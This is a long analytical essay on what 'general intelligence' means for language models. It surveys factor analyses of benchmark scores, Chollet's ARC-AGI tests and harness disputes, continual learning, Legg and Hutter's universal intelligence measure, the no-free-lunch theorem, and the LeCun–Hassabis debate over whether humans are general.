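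Every correlation among the twelve tests was positive, with a mean of 0.73. The expected model, with four separate abilities beneath the general factor, didn't fit. The model that fit had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor's share comes from factor analysis. With these correlations, a first principal component would account for about 75%.

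Both figures are higher than the 40 to 50% typical of people. Ilić and Gignac suggest some mundane reasons. LLMs don't get tired, and half of the tests had more than 500 questions, so most of the scores contained little random error to weaken the correlations. There were also no spatial tests, and a narrower range of tests produces a stronger common factor.

Ilić and Gignac defined general intelligence by the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among test scores, so a population of weak models can have it as well as a population of strong ones. But they called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training. Gignac had already leaned towards achievement in *Defining Intelligence* (2024), written with Eva Szodorai, because a test of intelligence needs novel problems and it is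 hard to guarantee that a problem is new to a trained LLM.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, examined whether the factor had changed over time, using scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores existed, since early models had no scores on the newer benchmarks and developers had stopped reporting scores on the older ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component of these models' scores explained 90% of the variance.

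For the comparison over time, he left out GPQA Diamond. Omitting it raised the number of models with complete scores to 22, and he divided these models by release date.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

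In the second period, companies were all building larger models in much the same way, and scores on all the tests rose together. The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks models then began to specialise and to use tools such as code interpreters for some procedural work. His table of scores does not measure tool use, so his claim about tools is conjecture.

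The fall to 64% is based on four models. He accepts that this is too few to confirm a second factor, but it may also be too few to confirm a first. To check the third period, which has seven models, he randomly shuffled the scores thousands of times, and in about one shuffle in twenty the first component explained 64% or more of the variance. With only four models, chance would produce that result more often.

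Four tests that correlated as strongly as human tests usually do would give between 59% and 63%, so 64% is not especially low. If people have general intelligence in the psychometric sense, then a group of models at 64% has it too. Saturation could also have weakened the correlations. Leading models were approaching full marks on several of these benchmarks, and once they all score about the same, the small remaining differences are largely noise.

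The evidence of a decline is somewhat better on the five-benchmark battery, where the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer regards this as real divergence between models, because general progress has little time to affect the correlations within a period of a few months. But the fall corresponds to a drop in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71, and a single correlation measured on seven models could easily change that much by chance.

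Pooling models from different years, by contrast, inflates the correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, which produces strong correlations whatever the reason for the progress. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. All ten correlations remained positive, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The correction removes the effect of release date but not of size. A company may release a large and a small model on the same day, and the large one will usually win on every test.

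Krakauer also removed the common factor. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, but most of the other pairs now had negative correlations, which he took as a sign that models trade some abilities off against others. Much of this negative correlation is an artefact of removing the factor. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so after it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own general level on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to be about −0.25, and his was −0.24. The two clusters may well be real, but the negative correlations don't show that getting better at mathematics makes a model worse at code.

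### Larger sets of benchmarks

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a more recent and much larger sample, taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. A single organisation ran all the tests, which avoids the inconsistencies in scores that companies publish themselves. Of 421 model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice), 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Nothing in this sample suggests that the common factor had disappeared by the summer of 2026, although the models were released at different times.

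The general factor tracked release date closely. After Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true effect could be zero.

Zhu also used the average score on eleven benchmarks to predict scores on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. This average accounted for about 77% of the variance. Summarising the eleven benchmarks with three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. The usual statistical test detected only one factor, but with 96 configurations it can detect a second factor only if it is fairly large, and a smaller one might still help with prediction.

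Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker first component, which explained about half the variance, in a broader set of benchmarks that included computer use, games and video. Filling in the many missing scores may also have affected the result. All the weights on this component were positive. A second, borderline component picked out models that were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test, for example, typically predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test would.

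*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 entries for open models, many of them variants of a few originals, on six benchmarks. A general factor plus one factor for each benchmark described the answers best overall. Scores on the general factor rose steadily with the number of weights in the model. Instruction training was associated with higher scores on the factor specific to following instructions and, less reliably, with lower scores on a factor specific to long reasoning puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

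| Study | Test-takers | Benchmarks | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% (factor analysis) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (principal component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor analysis) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% (principal component) |

Some studies find more than one factor. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and Ryan Burnell and others had earlier found three. Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used a lenient rule that keeps any component with more variance than a single test, whereas Zhu kept only components larger than random data would produce. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of rating what tasks demand of AI, attributes such conflicts partly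 to test batteries that cover too few abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

### From a common factor to general intelligence

Even if the factor is real and strong, it describes differences within a population and does not measure the range of tasks any one member can do. If someone tested two hundred chess engines on openings, middlegames and endgames, the stronger engines would do better on all three and the first component would be very large, but none of the engines could translate a sentence. Conversely, a hundred identical copies of a machine that could do every job in the economy would have no g, because there would be no differences between them.

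Krakauer's scores for individual models have the same limitation. On his scale from 0 to 100, Llama 2 70B Chat gets 0 and o1-preview gets 100 only because they came last and joint first among the nineteen models. This is also why g can't measure how humans compare with chimpanzees, which is the comparison some people have in mind when they call humans generally intelligent.

The common factor also doesn't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise all the scores together. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, because a company that can afford more computing power and data for every subject will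 lead on most tests either way. Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Still, the positive manifold didn't have to appear. A market of specialised systems, with one for Go, one for translation and one for reading scans, would show no general factor, since most of them would fail most of the tests. LLMs do have one, which distinguishes them from narrow AI, and Krakauer's adjustment for release date did not remove the factor. It is also useful, because a buyer who knows a model's average on eleven benchmarks can make a good guess at its score on the twelfth.

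Another argument for calling LLMs generally intelligent is consistency. Psychologists attribute general intelligence to people based on the same statistics, even though the correlations are weaker in people and there is no agreement about their cause. It would be odd to require a proven mechanism only for LLMs. Krakauer accepts this much: "In strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence". He doesn't think this brings them any closer to AGI, and would rather measure how many dimensions their abilities have.

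On the psychometric definition he is right, and anyone who uses "general" in that sense can apply it to LLMs as a group. But LLMs and people aren't fully comparable here. AI developers know the main benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores on them, whereas children don't take intelligence tests after a company has studied the questions and paid for practice on similar ones. The contingent explanation is therefore a much stronger alternative for LLMs than for people. And when people call an LLM generally intelligent, they usually mean that it has psychological g, a shared capacity that these statistics can't establish.

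Epoch AI proposes telling the two worlds apart by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, that no model has trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for the models.

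## General as the ability to learn something new

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted a test that would be new to both a machine and its developers. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score proves little if the developers knew the tasks in advance. For example, in the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of the problems himself, so the program's success showed his intelligence rather than its own.

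Chollet describes two ways to "buy" skill. Developers can build knowledge in, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or add training data. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

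In the extreme case, the system is a lookup table that stores a good response to every situation it has met and answers a new situation with the response to the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike that data. If LLMs have broad skills because their training data covers many tasks, developers have given them many skills at once, but Chollet cares about how little a system needs to learn a skill it doesn't yet have.

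### Skill per unit of information

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the task departs from that experience. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

The quantities other than skill come from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. All three are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program already implicit in the system before training. Experience is the relevant information in the practice material that is still new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program found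 in neither the starting system nor the simplest solution to the practice material. The full formula also weights each task by how much we value it and averages over the different ways training could go.

Suppose two programs learn a card game from the same recorded hands and both reach a skill of 1. Both start with priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The first program absorbs the hands in one pass, so its experience is 0.3. The second needs repeated passes, and the facts it hasn't absorbed count as new information each time, so its experience is 1.1. The first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and the second 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. They would rank as equals on a test of card-playing, but by Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent.

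A third program, with a winning strategy written into it, would need no practice. It would still score close to zero, because it starts with the solution, which leaves no generalisation difficulty.

Nobody can calculate this score for an LLM, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Chollet offered the definition as a useful guide for research and said that other definitions could also be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it.

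### Three generations of puzzles

In place of the formula, Chollet built a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the exact answer for a new grid. In one task, the examples show a diagonal line bouncing off a red obstacle, and the test-taker must continue the line in the new grid. The tasks require no language or schooling, only knowledge that developmental psychologists think infants already have, such as the idea that objects persist, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry. No two tasks are alike, and some stay private so that developers can't prepare for them.

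ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires several steps of reasoning, with rules that depend on one another or symbols that stand for something. A grid might contain a small key that pairs numbers of holes with colours. The solver must recognise the key, count the holes in each larger shape, and recolour the shapes to match. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 in the first version.

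ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of possible moves, and gets no instructions, not even about what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In the game tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out by trial and error what the guards do and how a level ends. Chollet had listed the lack of this kind of interaction as a weakness of his first test.

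To score a level, the human baseline number of moves is divided by the model's number of moves, and the result is squared. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, matching the human baseline, would get a total of 6.7%.

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run these tests, says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game solved it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

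### From 3% to 100%

LLMs made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet, who had long been sceptical of LLMs, said this showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had.

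Scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, against 60% for an average person. By December the best verified commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

*ARC-AGI-3* attributes part of that rise to practice. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the numbers that ARC tasks use for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, repeating this millions of times. The resulting skill comes from training data, whether or not anyone set out to beat the test. For the third version, ARC Prize therefore made the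 private games different from the public ones.

The new games remained difficult for models for about five months. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
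| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figures are from *ARC-AGI-3*, and Opus 4.6 had the best score of the four leading models tested. The 30.2% is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both GPT-6 Astra scores are from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The highest scores for November are in its *Results*. The standard-harness scores are from two posts by Mowshowitz. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports the 79%, and the later *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize for the 70.3%.

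With the more favourable harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than machines even once machines could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules of each game in its notes, using its own compact algebra.

Moves are only one measure of efficiency, though, and the score doesn't count how much a model thinks between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's 2019 paper also allows for efficiency in computation and energy, and the ranking could easily reverse by those measures. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tasks could differ more than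 a thousandfold in efficiency.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it warned from the start that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a similar worry about the whole approach, that the benchmark may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and he compared his hopes for the test with the old hope that chess programs would lead to broad intelligence.

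The scores of some other recent models give reason to take this worry seriously. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of that gap. Still, mastering the grid puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a simple game.

*ARC-AGI-3* warned in advance that developers might train their models on large numbers of imitation games. Outsiders can't check whether the developers of the leading models did this, so they can't estimate the denominator of Chollet's formula. Even so, a model that practised on one set of games and then beat most people at a deliberately different set has transferred some of what it learned. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive and said the key question was how robustly it could build such models of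 a situation. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists many other proposed tests of general intelligence, some of which nobody had run on Astra by that September.

### The model or the whole system

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness, because a future AGI wouldn't need human help. It had some evidence that scores achieved with harnesses are misleading. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness contained human insight into particular games that didn't carry over to this one.

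OpenAI objected to how the official setup handled memory. Its reasoning models think privately before each reply, and the setup discarded that thinking after every move. The model still had a record of its moves and its brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest parts too. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when space runs out. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

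ARC Prize replied that the fair way to compare models was a common setup without any company's special settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both sides had a point, and since September ARC Prize has reported results from two setups, or harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. On the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. On this test, keeping its earlier thoughts helped the model far more than increasing its reasoning effort did.

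The models' ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness but below it in the list of highest scores.

It seems odd to deny a machine its memory and then call it a poor learner, since people use the whole system and nobody tests humans without their memory. But if the whole system counts, so does whatever its designers put into it, and even a strategy guide for the test would count as the system's own learning. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the same harness would help with tasks its designers didn't have in mind. Retained reasoning and compaction meet this standard because OpenAI uses them for ordinary conversations and programming, but the harness that scored 97.1% on one game and nothing on another doesn't.

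Some cases are harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it, without changing the model's weights. The 99% overstates what one attempt would achieve, because the team reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Writing down a theory and testing it is general advice that would help in many fields, but a human had to supply it. By September Astra was writing symbolic models of the games in its own notes, without that harness.

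The boundary between a model and what outsiders add to it keeps moving. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that outsiders first added step-by-step reasoning to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The adapter score is the better guide to whether a product can learn new tasks, while the Standard score better shows how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to remember.

### A child's share of text

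Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not answer an older objection, that language models need far more data than people do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the age of thirteen, and a model trained on ten trillion tokens has had about a hundred thousand times as much language. If intelligence is the efficiency of learning, such a model seems to do very poorly.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who argue that current LLMs already have general intelligence, answer that a slow learner can still be a master. They are right about mastery, and we don't usually think less of an expert who took a long time to become one. But this won't persuade Chollet, who regards mastery as a product of intelligence, not a measure of it. The reply works for people who care about what a system can do now, and they need a different sense of "general" from his.

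A better reply, on Chollet's own terms, is that the answer depends on which learner we measure. He distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from a "skill program", the frozen result of that learning. If we treat the whole process of pretraining as the learner, it needs an enormous amount of data to produce a competent network. But we can also treat the finished model as the learner, and it picked up dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. Chollet gave the trained network as his example of a skill program in 2019, when finished models could hardly be treated as learners, but a network that works out the rules of a new game as it plays is also a learner.

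The formula counts the finished model's training as priors, but only the part relevant to the task. Ten trillion tokens of recipes and court judgments add almost nothing to the priors for a maze game, while practice on thousands of maze games would add a lot. So the content of the training text matters more here than the amount, which is what people usually compare with a child's.

Defenders of LLMs sometimes add that evolution did the child's pretraining. Chollet thinks natural selection can't pass on enough information for this. It can pass on only what stays stable over very long periods and affects survival, so he expects human priors to be few, ancient and mostly shared with other primates. Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, so counting words understates their experience. Neither point obviously closes a gap of a hundred thousand to one. People still seem much more efficient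 at getting from birth to competence, but the best models, once trained, have caught up at learning small new tasks.

### Learning that does not last

An LLM can learn in its context or in its weights. The context is all the input available to the model at a given moment, such as the instructions, the moves so far in a game and its own notes. If a model finds that touching a red square opens a gate, that discovery goes into the context and the weights don't change.

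Changing the weights requires a training algorithm. Strong entries in the ARC contests did this on a small scale with test-time training, in which the system briefly trains on a puzzle's own examples before answering. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the technique reached 53.5% on the first test in 2024. In 2025 the winning team used it with a model of only four billion weights and scored 24% on the second test. Where a system stores a lesson doesn't determine how long it keeps it, because a contest entry can discard its weight changes after each puzzle, while a note saved in a file can last for years.

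"Continual learning" usually means lasting learning, in which a system keeps adding skills without losing old ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* cites Steinbauer and colleagues, who propose it as one of six pillars of efficient general intelligence. Continual learning is difficult because training on new material tends to overwrite weights that older abilities depend on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers would also have to keep retesting a model that changed every day.

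The systems behind the ARC-AGI-3 results of late 2026 retain what they learn mostly through notes and summaries. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex keep the model's reasoning in the conversation and summarise when the conversation grows too long. In another harness that ARC Prize tried, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote small libraries of code for its own use in each game. These methods preserve a good deal, but neither of ARC Prize's main harnesses changes the model's weights. Astra starts its hundredth game with the same weights as its first, and it loses anything it learned in between unless software saves it and puts it back into the context.

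Companies add new knowledge and skills to the weights by training another version, and they now do this often. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-6 on 2 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A series of models can improve this way even though no single model permanently learns anything from its users. The company still decides what goes into each round of training.

Whether this forgetting counts against generality depends on the definition. For simplicity, Chollet's formula has the learner begin every task with a blank state, so a model that forgets each game can still get full marks. He notes that the formula could be extended to lifelong learning. Similarly, Henry Molaison's scores on intelligence tests remained normal after brain surgery in 1953 left him unable to form most new lasting memories. But he had already had 27 years of ordinary learning, and he could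 not have trained for a new profession.

A person can finish each game in ARC-AGI-3 in about twenty minutes. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and many of those skills take people years to learn. A nurse in her second year on a ward, for example, relies on what she learned from hundreds of patients in her first, much of which she would struggle to write down.

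## General as universal, and whether humans are general

ARC Prize's definition of AGI uses human skills as the standard. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence", wanted a standard that would work equally well for a fly, a program or a person. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' informal definitions and reduced them to the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then widened the range to include every environment a computer could simulate.

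### Adding up every environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a clever player notices after a while and changes the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this framework, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

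An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is a sum over all environments μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent. E contains every environment, including random ones, that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ.

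The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Some weighting is needed because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program has 1/1,024, so total failure in the first lowers an agent's score as much as total failure in 128 environments like the second.

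Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Because 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test, Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

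Deep Blue has a very low Υ because chess is a single environment with a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. A crude learner that only records which action has led to reward after each observation scores higher, since many environments have some regularity it can exploit. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Υ depends only on an agent's results, so even an impossibly large lookup table would count as intelligent if it worked, whereas Chollet's measure depends on how efficiently a system learns.

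Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K, like Chollet's formula, depends on finding a shortest program. Finding a program for an environment shows that K is at most that program's length. Proving that no shorter program would do requires knowing what all the shorter programs produce. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. AIXI isn't computable either. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating Υ by testing agents on randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness tried to develop a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

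The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a translator program, but with a 20-bit translator, a weight can change by a factor of about a million, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, but admitted they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

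Legg and Hutter didn't assume that people would do well on their measure of universal intelligence, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human sense organs. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a person.

### Why there is no free lunch, and why it matters less than it seems

Some critics said the "no free lunch" theorem made universal intelligence impossible. To illustrate the theorem, suppose an unknown rule assigns yes or no to each of four inputs, A, B, C and D. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A learner sees that the answers for A, B and C are all yes, and must predict the answer for D. Only two of the 16 rules fit those answers, and one gives yes for D and the other gives no. If all 16 rules are equally likely, either prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The same is true whatever the first three answers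 are, so a learner that expects patterns to continue does no better on average than one that expects them to break.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a general version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible rule is equally likely, no learner can beat guessing on average, because the answers it has seen give no information about the ones it hasn't. This doesn't rule out general-purpose learning, although people often think it does.

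In the example, suppose "always yes" and "always no" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other 14 rules each have a probability of 1/28. After three yeses, "always yes" is seven times as likely as the only other rule that fits, so a learner that predicts yes will be right seven times out of eight.

Treating all rules as equally likely means assuming that the world is noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules for assigning yes-or-no answers to 100 inputs, and fewer than one in a thousand can be described in fewer than 90 bits. The rest are close to random lists of answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks' built-in biases suit that structure.

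Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ, because Υ gives simple environments more weight. They allowed that some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. A preference for simplicity is still an assumption about the world, and a learner that relied on it would do badly in a world where patterns usually broke. So every learner needs some bias, but the same bias can work for a very wide range of tasks.

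### LeCun, Hassabis and Magnus Carlsen

Whether people are general became a public dispute in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, the term refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He said people are terrible at chess because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves. Computers have been able to do calculus for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

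Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this sense, he said, brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer. He also thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

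*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., February 2026) considers two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an educated adult can do a wide range of things, and the second is that people can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The paper argues that both are circular, because each defines generality by human abilities and then finds that humans have it.

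Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. Computers play far better, and a program that beats Carlsen is no longer especially hard to write. People also can't echolocate as well as some animals. On this view, humans have a remarkable ability to adapt within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

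They reply to Hassabis that humans are neither universal nor general in his sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Goldfeder and colleagues then set three criteria for a useful definition of AGI. It must be feasible, so that a system could meet it at least in theory, consistent, so that anything it calls general really is general, and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly across all computable environments. They reject Chollet's as inconsistent because he says human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Their replacement, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence",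 drops the word "general".

### Does "general" have to mean "everything"?

The consistency criterion is a problem for Chollet only if "general" means "everything". People rarely use the word that way. A general store doesn't stock everything, and a general practitioner sends some patients to specialists. If the word meant "everything", it would not apply to any finite system, so it would be useless for comparing them. LeCun more or less concludes this, but it is also a good reason to keep the ordinary meaning.

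The charge of infeasibility seems misplaced too, because Υ is a scale with no pass mark. No finite agent can reach AIXI's score, but one can still score higher than another. Simple environments also contribute most of the total, so an agent doesn't need to be strong at everything to do well.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share. If learning transfers, effort spent on algebra also helps with physics and accounting. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they conflict, so how breadth affects performance has to be tested by experiment. They point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers built it for that one problem. A specialist may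 well beat a generalist with the same resources, but being worse at protein folding would not make the generalist less general.

The chess example has the same weakness, since it concerns how well Carlsen plays rather than how many things he could learn. Legg and Hutter used chess to make nearly the opposite point. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Echolocation is a better example for LeCun's side because it is a gap in the range of human abilities.

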